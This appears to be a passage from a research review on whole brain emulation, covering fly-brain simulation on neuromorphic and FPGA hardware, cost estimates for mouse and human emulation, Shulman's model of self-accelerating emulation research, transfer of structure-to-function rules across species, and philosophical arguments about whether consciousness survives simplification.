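To check the result, the researchers compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten runs with its rate in Brian 2, and most neurons matched well. STACS reproduced the remaining differences when given the same approximations, which is good evidence that the approximations caused them. The tests with random firing are less informative about the fly, because the researchers made the synapses too weak to affect anything, so these tests measure only how fast the chips deliver spikes. The speeds also exclude recording, which slowed the chips considerably, so an engineer who wants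 to watch the neurons while checking a simplification would get less speed.

A much cheaper machine can now simulate a fly's brain and nerve cord in real time. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) simulated the male fly's 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections on a single field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The chip took 86.83 milliseconds on average to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, or about 1.15 times real-time speed.

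Memory was the main obstacle here too. Each neuron's state originally took 41 bits, so the states together needed slightly more memory than the chip has. Keeping them in external memory would have required moving about 17 gigabytes a second, nearly seven times what the link to that memory could carry. Ye compressed each state to 24 bits by storing unusually large values less precisely. Only about 42% of spikes then matched the uncompressed version exactly, but overall activity stayed very similar, with a correlation of at least 0.99. A second change cut memory traffic by more than half and gave identical results in every test. When a neuron fires, the chip queues one short note and looks up the neuron's connections when the spike is due, instead of queuing a separate record for every connection.

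Ye also tested the network on handwritten digits, which a trained readout of 554 neurons had to identify. The compressed network gave the same answer as the uncompressed one for all 10,000 images. A cruder 24-bit format removed 63% of the spikes but scored slightly better than the original, 87.8% against 86.9%, so judging the simplification by score alone would have favored a version that badly disrupted the network's activity.

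For a robot, the slowest moments matter more than the average. When Ye showed the simulated fly an all-white image for a minute, each 100 milliseconds of simulated time took 108 milliseconds on average, so the simulation fell steadily behind real time. Some bright patterns also made it run late. A robot that has to dodge a hand would need spare computing capacity for moments when a lot is happening in front of it.

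Neither team timed the fly on a GPU. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the fly brain would fit comfortably on one, but that doesn't tell us how fast it would run. Wang's comparison therefore shows that neuromorphic chips were faster than two programs on conventional processors, but not how they would compare with a well-written GPU program.

### What a mouse or a human would cost

Simplifying an already simple neuron model would save even less in mammals, because their neurons have more synapses each. The fly has about 360 synapses per neuron. The simulated mouse cortex that Dueweke describes has 26 billion synapses and almost ten million neurons, or about 2,600 synapses per neuron. With the point-neuron values from the fly example, synapses would account for about 70% of the arithmetic in such a cortex, so eliminating the neurons' share entirely would reduce the total by a factor of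 only 1.4.

Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest neurons would need about 20 GPUs, with 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 quadrillion operations per second. A human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs, which would still lose time moving data. For neurons with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mouse brain to need a fairly small cluster and a human brain to need one close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s at the time. They warn that using hundreds of compartments per neuron would raise the requirements in proportion.

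Measured speeds at human scale are much lower. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion point neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. Their model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons attributes this mainly to communication, since the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for data from each other. The model also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, which he estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Schons acknowledges that real-time emulation on 20,000 GPUs would therefore need much better chips and connections between them than the Fudan team had.

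The 2026 memo expressing doubt that emulation will affect the development of advanced AI also estimates 20,000 GPUs for a human brain, but by a different method. It assumes five-compartment neurons and synapses that can learn, but reduces the computation by using event-driven simulation and less precise numbers. The number of chips then depends on the memory needed to store about 170 trillion synapses. The central estimate also assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to be safe in a detailed brain model. Without that deletion, the number of chips doubles to 40,000, so the agreement with Schons is partly a coincidence.

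One emulated person would need 20,000 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. According to the memo, the highest practical speed is about five times real time. Each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update them all. At five times real time, a 0.1-millisecond step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for delivering spikes. At ten times real time, the step has to finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

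Simpler neurons would increase speed here but save little money. Replacing the five compartments with a point neuron could shorten the 11-microsecond calculation by a factor of about thirty. The emulation might then run tens of times faster than real time before the delay in sending messages between chips limited its speed. But the hourly bill would hardly change, because the chips would still have to store the same synapses. Cheaper emulations would need fewer synapses, or synapses that take up less memory.

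The memo concludes that emulations would not compete with AI on cost. Even at five times real time, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The 20,000 chips running the emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. According to the memo, distillation might make emulations far cheaper, but it is doubtful that a distilled copy would stay faithful over months or years. The memo also argues that a purpose-built AI would probably still do the same work for less, because evolution shaped the brain around the limits of living tissue and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. Emulations would then be worth the price only for work that needs a particular person.

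Those prices describe an early emulation on hardware of the mid-2020s. They would matter less if emulations could quickly make themselves cheaper.

### Shulman's growth model

Carl Shulman considered that possibility in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), a reply to Hanson's scenario. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, a project can use emulations to improve the emulation software. If each emulation then needs less computation, the same hardware can run more engineers, who may find further reductions sooner.

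Shulman described this with three quantities. The stock of research, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. The hardware, h, stays fixed in the short run. The efficiency, e, is how many emulated researchers one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on how much research the project has already done. Research then accumulates at the rate

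ds/dt = h·e(s)

He stated the model in words without solving it, but the main cases are simple. Let s<sub>0</sub> be the research done at the start and c a constant.

If research no longer improves efficiency, e is constant and

s = s<sub>0</sub> + h·e·t

The same number of researchers do the same amount of work every year.

If efficiency rises in proportion to research, so that e = c·s, then

s = s<sub>0</sub> · exp(h·c·t)

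Research doubles at regular intervals, and so does the number of researchers.

If efficiency rises faster than research, for example as e = c·s<sup>2</sup>, then

s = s<sub>0</sub> / (1 − h·c·s<sub>0</sub>·t)

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and s becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(h·c·s<sub>0</sub>). In reality, some physical limit would stop the growth first.

Suppose a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of work already done and enough hardware to run 1,000 emulated researchers. The table shows where it would stand after nine years. It includes an intermediate case, between efficiency staying constant and rising in proportion to research, in which efficiency rises with the square root of research.

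| How efficiency depends on research | Researcher-years done | Emulated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Square root of s | 21,000 | 1,450 |
| Proportional to s | 24,600 | 2,460 |
| Square of s | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A year later, the last project would reach infinity.

In this model, Hanson's expectation of easy early savings that soon run out is an efficiency that climbs steeply and then levels off:

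e = E·s/(s + K)

E is the highest efficiency the software can reach, and K is the amount of research that gets it halfway there. While the amount of research done, s, is much smaller than K, efficiency is nearly proportional to s and the project grows exponentially. Once s is much larger than K, efficiency is nearly constant and research grows linearly. Hanson's expectation therefore leads to a short burst of exponential growth, followed by the constant-efficiency case.

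If the efficiency of emulations levels off after a thousandfold rise, the project would still have a million researchers instead of its original 1,000. They could do a great deal of research on other subjects, but they could no longer make emulations much more efficient.

Shulman thought explosive growth was likely, mainly because of hardware. When emulations first become cheaper than human engineers, a few thousand humans will still have been making substantial progress, so some easy ways to reduce the computation must remain. A government could then give the project a large share of the country's computers, enough in his view for "many millions of copies". A sudden increase in h speeds up every case in the table. With ten times the hardware, progress that took nine years takes less than one.

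The cost estimates above suggest that running that many copies is a long way off. The 2026 memo projects that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per emulation, all of them could run 5,000 emulated people, about as many as the human workforce Shulman had in mind. Running millions would require far more chips, or emulations that need hundreds of times less computing power. Shulman's scenario begins only after emulations have become cheaper than human workers, so it assumes that someone has already achieved most of that reduction.

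The model also treats a thousand researchers working for one year as equal to one researcher working for a thousand years. But some research can't be divided up or hurried. Testing whether a simplified emulation remembers what it learned a month ago takes a simulated month, and a team that needs new recordings from living animals has to work at the animals' pace.

A blind search for simplifications has a weaker version of the same loop, even though emulated flies can't do research. If each fly takes less compute to emulate, the same hardware can run more trials per day, which helps the search find the next saving sooner. In the fly example, simplifying the neurons through this loop could cut the compute per trial by a factor of up to 29,000. After that, simplifying the neurons further would cut it by less than a factor of four, because of the compute still required for the synapses.

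## Whether results from small animals carry over to larger brains

Modellers who emulate a fly brain to prepare for emulating a mouse brain need two kinds of result to carry over, namely which details they can leave out and how to infer a neuron's function from a scan. They need the second because nobody can record most of a mouse's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues rely mainly on this second kind. They want to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can hope to measure both, and then apply the rule to brains where researchers can measure only the structure in full.

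To state the inference exactly, let s be everything a scan records about a neuron and its synapses, such as their shapes, sizes and labelled molecules. Let θ be the numbers a model needs, such as the neuron's threshold and the strength of each synapse. In the small animal, researchers measure both and fit a rule h:

θ ≈ h(s)

In the larger brain they measure s, calculate θ from the rule, run the model, and compare it with the few recordings they have. This works only under three conditions:

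- The scan contains enough information to determine θ.
- The same rule holds in both animals.
- The larger brain has few parts that are unlike anything in the smaller one.

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, call such a rule a compiler. Their compiler would give a range of likely values for each number, because synapses that look alike can behave differently. They argue that wiring and shape alone don't meet the first condition, so the scan must also show molecules. They also say that learning the rule requires molecular scans and controlled experiments on the same tissue, and that these data do not yet exist.

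### How much of each brain researchers can record

The table combines Schons's figures for the share of neurons that researchers have recorded at once with details from the 2025 report.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of total | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | over 70,000 | about 80% | only about one image per second |
| Roundworm | about 150 | about 50% | the worm's movements |
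| Mouse | up to 1 million | 1 to 2% | light scatters in deep tissue |
| Fruit fly | about 1,500 | about 1% | air-filled breathing tubes; tiny, crowded cells |
| Human | hundreds | about 0% | electrodes require surgery and reach little tissue |

The best microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a living mouse's brain. Schons expects that recording a whole mouse brain is decades away, and that recording a human brain is centuries away, if that is possible at all. Scanning has no such limit, because a laboratory can cut a dead brain into pieces and image them in parallel for as long as necessary.

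The data on small animals are also incomplete. The zebrafish's wiring diagram is unfinished, and the fly's recordings cover very little of its brain. Fly researchers can partly make up for the missing recordings by recording one type of neuron at a time and combining results from many flies.

### Reasons to expect transfer

Neurons in very different animals work in similar ways. Hodgkin and Huxley derived their equations from a squid, and modellers use equations of the same form for rats and mice. So a rule about ion channels or synapses might carry over between brains with different layouts. Kording and colleagues would learn the rule from these components instead of whole circuits, so they could apply it to any circuit built from similar parts.

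Some evidence shows that structure predicts function. Schons cites an experiment on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse predicted its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simple model of about 3,000 zebrafish brainstem neurons, based on the wiring of one fish. It correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies within each group of neurons, as measured in 20 other fish. Results should carry over most easily for circuits that don't depend on exact parameter values. For example, Minnick and colleagues cite a model of the fly's sense of direction that worked over a wide range of values.

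Errors about individual neurons may also do less harm in larger brains, because each neuron matters less. In a mouse, the rule may only have to be right about the average cell of each type, rather than about nearly every neuron as in a worm.

There is also evidence that patterns of activity are similar across species. *CAPT* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) trained a network to predict brain activity using recordings of about 274,000 neurons from eight mice. For each new animal, the main network was frozen and only some parameters describing the animal's neurons and the recording session were adjusted. The network predicted activity in zebrafish and worms better than rival models, though its advantage was generally smaller than in the original mice. But it doesn't use wiring, and it needs recordings from every new animal. Researchers who want to emulate a large brain need a rule because they lack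 those recordings.

Transfer between animals doesn't always work, even within a species. Zanichelli and colleagues report that training on two other zebrafish did not improve one model's predictions for the *ZAPBench* fish, although they caution against concluding much from one attempt. In mice, however, a network trained on activity in the visual cortex of eight animals helped predict activity in others.

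### Reasons to doubt it

The same molecule can have opposite effects in different animals. In a fly's brain, glutamate mostly inhibits neurons, whereas in a mouse's brain it is the main excitatory transmitter. If a mouse model used a rule learned from flies that glutamate is inhibitory, most of its excitatory synapses would have the wrong sign. Biologists know about this difference and would correct for it, but they may not know about others. Mice also have cell types and receptors that flies lack, so flies can't provide training data for these.

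Learning also makes it harder to apply results from small animals to larger brains. Wiring is similar from one fly to the next, while synaptic wiring in mice also varies with experience. In the fly models, shuffling connections among neurons of the same type left the feeding response intact. The same shuffle in a mouse's cortex could erase what the mouse had learned, even if its reflexes still worked.

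Memories must also last longer in a mouse than in a fruit fly, because fruit flies typically live for one to three months and laboratory mice for two to three years. Suppose a simplified model lets the synapses that store a memory weaken by 1% a day. After a month they still have 74% of their strength, and a simulated fly might pass every memory test. After two years they have less than 0.1%. A human emulation would have to keep some memories for decades.

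Fly models also show how much can depend on physiology that a wiring diagram doesn't record. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compares a model of the fly's mushroom body, which learns odours, with versions that have altered wiring. The real wiring did better both when the modellers tuned the physiology to suit it and when they tuned each version separately. But when they used the mix of cell subtypes that imaging implies, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all. If that mix is correct, a rule fitted to the successful version would be wrong even for flies.

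A rule that worked in mice might fail in humans. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study in which neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those in mice. If each input is correspondingly stronger in primates, a rule based on mouse synapses would make simulated primate neurons fire too little.

### A simplification that is safe in a fly and unsafe in a mouse

Gornet and Scheffer replaced each of the fly's T4 motion detectors with a single node, and the cells still detected the direction of motion. The same change can prevent a mouse neuron from performing its function.

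Suppose a neuron in the mouse's visual cortex has four inputs. A and B connect to one branch, C and D to another. A branch produces a local spike only when both of its inputs are active, and one local spike is enough to fire the neuron. The neuron therefore fires when A and B are active together, or C and D, but not when only A and C or only B and D are active.

A point neuron adds up its inputs, which have strengths a, b, c and d, and fires when the total reaches a threshold T. To copy the original neuron, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

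a + b ≥ T, c + d ≥ T, a + c < T, b + d < T

Adding the first two inequalities gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2T. Adding the last two gives a + b + c + d < 2T. These can't both be true, so no choice of strengths works. If the modeller makes the point neuron respond to both correct pairs, it must also respond to at least one wrong pair.

If A and B signal two edges of one object, and C and D two edges of another, the simplified neuron would sometimes respond to edges that don't belong together. Testing the simulated mouse only on complete objects would not reveal the fault. The modeller could fix it with little extra computation by giving each branch its own unit, but would first have to know that the branches mattered.

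This neuron is invented, and real ones are less tidy. But it took a seven-layer network to copy a detailed model of a rat's cortical neuron, which shows that the branches of mammalian neurons can do complicated computations.

### From a cubic millimetre to a simulated human brain

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. The mapping project, MICrONS, involved more than 150 scientists and took over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before scanning the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos and other images. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) reports matched wiring and activity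 for about 12,000 excitatory cells. These are the best existing data for testing a rule for inferring function from structure in a mammal, but they come from one animal and lack the molecular labels that Kording and colleagues want. By January 2025, people had corrected only about 1,700 of the reconstructed axons.

A model of mouse visual cortex, which has 230,000 neurons according to the Allen Institute, is smaller than a whole-cortex simulation but better tested. Its modellers gave about 52,000 neurons detailed shapes and surrounded them with point neurons. They adjusted the connections until firing rates matched recordings, and independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. But a later study found that matching firing rates had not been enough to get the circuit right, since the model's electrical currents at different depths didn't match those in real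 mice. The researchers improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005, long before anyone had mapped much mammalian wiring. Its largest recent model represents 36 cubic millimetres of the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch, with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The modellers placed neurons according to measured densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the number of synapses was realistic. The model responded to simulated whisker movements with realistic timing and reproduced the results of some experiments in which researchers silenced neurons.

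Blue Brain's modellers also filled gaps in their data on young rats with measurements from mice and adult rats, and used data from two parts of the touch cortex to model the whole region. They tested the model partly on whisker responses, even though the region it represents doesn't specialise in whiskers. Critics, including the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, object that the model's wiring is only statistically realistic. Since different combinations of parameters can produce similar activity, matches between the model's activity and real recordings don't show that the borrowed measurements were right.

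The simulated mouse cortex that Dueweke describes covers 86 regions, and its builders used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. It shows that a supercomputer can simulate detailed neurons at this scale. But nobody has a synapse-by-synapse map of a whole mouse cortex, so the model can't be used to test whether such a map determines what the cortex does.

Human-scale models use simpler neurons and even less wiring data. In 2021, Japanese researchers reported a cerebellum model of 68 billion point neurons that ran 578 times slower than real time. It reproduced a reflexive eye movement, with firing rates in the range measured in animals. The wiring in the Fudan model of 86 billion neurons came from brain scans of the project's leader, Jianfeng Feng, which were far too coarse to show single cells. After fitting, the model's simulated brain scans had a correlation of 0.75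 with real ones across the cortex. Each point in such a scan averages tens of thousands of neurons, so many different wirings could produce the same result.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing errors. The work would take up to 17 years.

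Correcting errors has since become much cheaper. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, lets a person check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, 84 times the rate assumed in the Wellcome estimate. If the cost fell in proportion, corrections would cost $83 million to $250 million, about as much as imaging. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, expects to cut the total cost at least a hundredfold by giving each neuron a random combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell.

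Schons now estimates $150 million to $250 million for equipment and other initial costs, plus $30 million to $90 million for each brain. A first mouse connectome would cost $180 million to $340 million. At the middle of each range, five brains would cost about $100 million each. These estimates assume that software will soon do nearly all the corrections. Schons multiplies by a thousand to estimate about $100 billion for the first map of a human brain. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) also suggests that mouse connectomes could soon be within reach and that human ones are much further off.

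Learning the rule could cost more than making the map. Schons suggests learning it from mice directly, by recording two separate cubic millimetres of each mouse's brain for about 10 hours and then scanning them with molecular labels. This would provide 20 "cubic-millimetre-hours" per mouse. He doesn't know whether a useful rule would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these. At his estimate of $0.5 million to $5 million per cubic millimetre, the costs would be:

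| Data needed (mm³-hours) | Mice | Cubic millimetres | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | $5 million to $50 million |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | $50 million to $500 million |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | $500 million to $5 billion |

This plan doesn't depend on the fly's rule holding in mice. Studies of small animals could still save money by showing which molecules are worth labelling, since every extra label adds work.

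### Which animals would test transfer best

Going from a fly to a mouse changes both the size of the brain and the kind of animal. If a rule that held in flies failed in mice, nobody would know which change was responsible. Other species can help separate these effects. A larval zebrafish is a vertebrate with about as many neurons as a fly, and a honeybee is an insect with roughly a million. *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult, has several hundred thousand neurons and could be used to test adult memory, which a week-old zebrafish can't.

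The zebrafish is the best place to start, because researchers can record most of its brain and are already reconstructing the wiring of the *ZAPBench* fish. Molecular data are also becoming available. *Neuronal Identity as an Organizational Basis for Analyzing Neural Population Dynamics* (2026) uses a dataset with both activity and gene expression for about 77,000 neurons in each of three zebrafish larvae. Bees and *Danionella* would need new wiring maps, which may become easier to make. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for the fly connectome, wants to apply his imaging method across biology.

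The retina is a good early test for mammals. Kording and colleagues propose it because experimenters can control the light that enters it and record the spikes that leave it. Its cell types are also well known. The group says its programme fails if it can't predict function from structure even in the retina.

A fair test in the zebrafish would compare three models of the same fish. One takes its parameters from a rule learned in flies, another from a rule learned in other zebrafish, and the last gives every neuron the same parameters. All three use the same wiring, and the researchers choose in advance which neurons to silence or stimulate. The results could count against transfer in two ways:

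- If the zebrafish rule works but the fly rule does no better than identical parameters, structure does determine function, but the rule differs between the animals.
- If neither rule does better than identical parameters, either the scans lack necessary information or the researchers had too little data to learn the rule.

Testing whether simplifications carry over from the fly to the zebrafish requires a detailed zebrafish model that already behaves correctly. Modellers would remove each detail that the fly model could work without and repeat the behavioural tests. If the simulated fish stopped hunting or forgot what it had learned, they would have to test that simplification again in every new species.

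## Whether a mind survives when its behaviour does

A simplified emulation could pass every behavioural test and still fail to preserve what its builders care about. They might want to preserve any of these:

- behaviour: what the animal does, and what it would do in other situations
- functional organisation: how the parts of its brain affect each other, whatever those parts consist of
- conscious experience: what it is like to be the animal, if it is like anything
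- identity: whether the emulation is the same individual, with the same memories

Each of these can survive without some of the others. A completely paralysed person has experiences and memories but no behaviour. Two people whose brains matched molecule for molecule would have the same organisation, but as the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Mind Uploading* (2014), killing one would not kill the other.

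The table shows what four simplifications might do. It leaves out their effects on experience, because those depend on which theory of consciousness is right.

| Change to the emulation | Behaviour | Organisation at the level of neurons | Individual memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge each neuron's compartments | kept, if the branches do no essential computing | mostly kept | kept, if every synapse keeps its strength |
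| Give all synapses of one type their average strength | innate behaviour mostly kept | connections kept, strengths changed | mostly lost |
| Replace a circuit with a distilled network | kept in conditions like the training data | lost inside the circuit | kept only if they affected the training data |
| Replace the brain with a table of responses | kept | lost | their effects on behaviour kept |

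### Functionalism and gradual replacement

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it affects. Neurons and silicon chips could both play that role. *Everything and More*, a critique of whole brain emulation, grants that this view is reasonable for beliefs, because a state that perception never caused and that played no part in reasoning would hardly count as a belief. The view is less obviously true of sensations, such as seeing green.

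Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that sensations depend on organisation too. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He specifies a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the other components and the input. Two systems with the same organisation at a fine enough grain, he claims, have the same experiences. His argument runs as follows:

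1. Suppose a silicon copy of a person's brain has the same organisation as the original but no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into the copy gradually, replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did.
3. The organisation never changes, so the person behaves, and judges their own experience, in the same way throughout.
4. Somewhere along the way, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
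5. Sudden vanishing is implausible, because replacing one neuron would then switch off a whole field of experience.
6. Fading is also implausible, because a half-replaced person would be wrong about nearly everything they felt, although their reasoning worked perfectly.
7. The copy therefore probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers imagines the half-replaced person, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red uniforms but sees only tepid pink, and complains about the noise although he hears only a distant rumble.

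A second argument concerns the kind of experience. Suppose a circuit of neurons produces the sensation of red where an equivalent silicon circuit would produce blue. Surgeons install the silicon circuit as a backup, with a switch between the two. When they flip the switch, the person's experience of an apple changes from red to blue. But the person doesn't notice, because the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than fading. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

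Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Joe would be implausibly wrong. John Searle suggested that a patient might know they were going blind, but hear their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain could not produce this new belief, since every part is still doing what it did before. According to Mogensen, Ned Block objects that Joe is not a healthy reasoner, because if his introspection gives wrong answers, it is malfunctioning, even though his parts interact normally.

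Mogensen's own reply avoids both sudden vanishing and fading. He supposes that a vivid experience is a particular pattern of activity across a brain, just as water is H<sub>2</sub>O, so the same pattern in silicon would not count. Halfway through the surgery, it is unclear whether the mixture of cells and chips is still a brain, so it is indeterminate whether Joe has his original experience, but he certainly has no other. He never sees a tepid pink, so he is never wrong about seeing red, and no single replacement ends his experience. This reply lets someone who already thinks that experience requires neural tissue keep that view without accepting Joe's strange condition, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt the view.

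### A machine that looks up its answers

Chalmers's silicon copy has a part for every neuron. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) had earlier described a machine that has no such parts but matches a person's behaviour. In his thought experiment, programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, since people can type only so many characters in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from that conversation. Each time the judge replies, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

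The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters by copying each one's moves against the other. Block accepts that Martians with a very different psychology from ours could be intelligent, but he thinks a search through stored replies is too simple to count as intelligence.

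Programmers could in principle extend the method from conversation to all behaviour, but even for a fly the table would be impossibly large. Suppose a fly's senses delivered just 10 bits every 15 milliseconds. One minute would contain 4,000 intervals, so the table would have to cover 2<sup>40,000</sup> possible histories, or about 10<sup>12,041</sup>. No engineer will ever simplify an emulation into such a table, but the example still shows that perfect behaviour in every situation does not establish what is happening inside. A distilled network falls between a brain and Block's machine, because it has to compute its response to a new input.

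Block's conclusion is about intelligence. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, apply similar reasoning to experience, using a circuit small enough to work through by hand. It has two parts, x and y, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u, outputs x, and updates both parts:

next x = y, next y = x XOR u

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If both parts start at 0 and the circuit receives a single 1 followed by zeros, it outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

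A table could store the right outputs for every input sequence up to some length. A chain of separate parts, with a new x and y for each step and signals that pass only forwards, could compute the same outputs. An observer who saw only inputs and outputs couldn't tell the table, the chain and the original circuit apart. But if an experimenter holds y at 0 from the third step onwards, the original circuit outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, because x has only zeros to copy. The table has no y to hold, and in the chain the experimenter would have to hold a different part at every step.

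Kanai and Ma argue that if experience depends on computation, it may depend on internal structure of this kind, so theorists have to compare how systems respond to interference with their parts. Silencing a neuron in a fly and in its emulation is one such comparison, and it tests organisation as well as behaviour. Kanai and Ma conclude that calling something a simulation does not show that it lacks experience, and that anyone who denies it experience should say which structure is missing. They do not claim that any present simulation is conscious.

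### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies experience with the causal structure of a physical system. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how much the system's parts constrain each other as a whole, beyond what they do separately. In a computer, the structure that matters under IIT is that of the hardware, not the program.

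Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude in *Consciousness* that a computer simulating a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses would not have the person's experience, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that a computer would probably divide into many parts with little causal structure, whatever program it ran. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analyse a basic stored-program computer that simulates another simple system. The two are functionally equivalent, but according to integrated information theory (IIT) they are not equivalent in experience, whichever function the computer simulates.

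If IIT is right, even a detailed fly emulation on an ordinary computer has no experience, so simplifying it cannot remove any. The theory allows for a conscious silicon brain, provided that its physical parts affect each other much as neurons do. Neuromorphic chips do not automatically meet this condition. When Wang and colleagues ran the fly brain on Loihi 2, each small processor handled around 90 neurons on average, so most neurons had no physical part of their own.

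Simplifying a silicon brain that did have such parts could change its experience in ways that no behavioural test would reveal. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that inactive elements count in IIT because they affect what the system could have done. Removing a neuron that stayed silent throughout the tests would leave all the recorded activity unchanged but might alter the experience.

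Engineers can convert a network with feedback loops into one whose signals only travel forwards, with the same outputs. IIT implies that the converted network has no experience, even though it would give all the same reports. Critics object that this makes the theory untestable. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defends the theory by arguing that healthy adults can check reports against their own experience, a check that would be missing in the converted system. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues against IIT by considering a conventional computer that gradually takes over the work of a person's neurons. IIT implies that the person would eventually lose their experience without any change in what they said about it.

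Kanai and Ma question two of the theory's assumptions. The first is that the relevant parts of a computer are its hardware elements. Combinations of elements might capture the computer's organisation better. The second is that a system can be conscious only at the scale where integration is greatest. Without this assumption, a simulated brain might have experience at the scale of its simulated neurons, regardless of what the transistors were doing.

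### Living bodies

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, connects experience with being alive. On such a view, Kanai and Ma write, experience might require features such as metabolism, cell membranes and an organism's maintenance of itself. A simulated fly may search for food, but it has no living cells that need it. If experience requires living material, no fly emulation on a computer feels anything, however detailed it is.

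People often defend the biological view by saying that simulated rain isn't wet. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer is still a computer. The two sides disagree over whether experience depends on material, as wetness does, or on organisation, as computing does. Kanai and Ma ask supporters of the biological view what metabolism contributes. If a computer could reproduce that contribution, an emulation should include it, and if not, the emulation fails.

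A cautious modeller would decide which details to remove by considering what experience might depend on. Current fly models leave out hunger and most hormones. If experience depends on how a body regulates itself rather than on its chemistry, a more complete emulation could include the processes that matter, but a modeller who then removed hunger to save computation would be removing one of them.

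### How much can engineers merge?

Someone who accepts that a computer emulation could be conscious must still decide how much detail it needs. Chalmers requires enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. He thinks that the level of neurons is probably enough and that a coarser level might be. Merging a neuron's compartments should therefore not change any experience the emulation has, if the simpler neuron responds to every input as the detailed one did. The molecules in a living neuron change constantly. If such changes could alter experience without altering function, Chalmers says, our experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing.

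Making neurons share hardware need not destroy the mind either. Chalmers imagines tiny people doing the work of neurons, then fewer people each handling more neurons, until one person does everything using written records of each neuron's state. A processor that updates thousands of neurons in turn works in much the same way. The neurons are still separate components because each has its own state.

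Replacing many components with one is a bigger change. Suppose engineers replace a thousand neurons in a person's visual cortex with a distilled network that sends the rest of the brain the same signals those neurons would have sent. The person still judges that the uniforms are bright red, because the neurons that form this judgement receive the same input as before. If the merger had dimmed the person's experience, they would be as badly mistaken about it as Joe. This is the best argument that merging is safe, and it applies even when the replacement isn't one-for-one. Chalmers also allows for gradual uploading that replaces entire brain areas with computational circuits.

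But engineers could repeat the step until a single component had replaced the whole brain. That component would only need to give the right response to every input, so it could be Block's table. Even Chalmers's condition about grain doesn't clearly exclude this, since one component with enough possible states also determines how the system would behave. Either the table has experiences, or the argument fails at some point.

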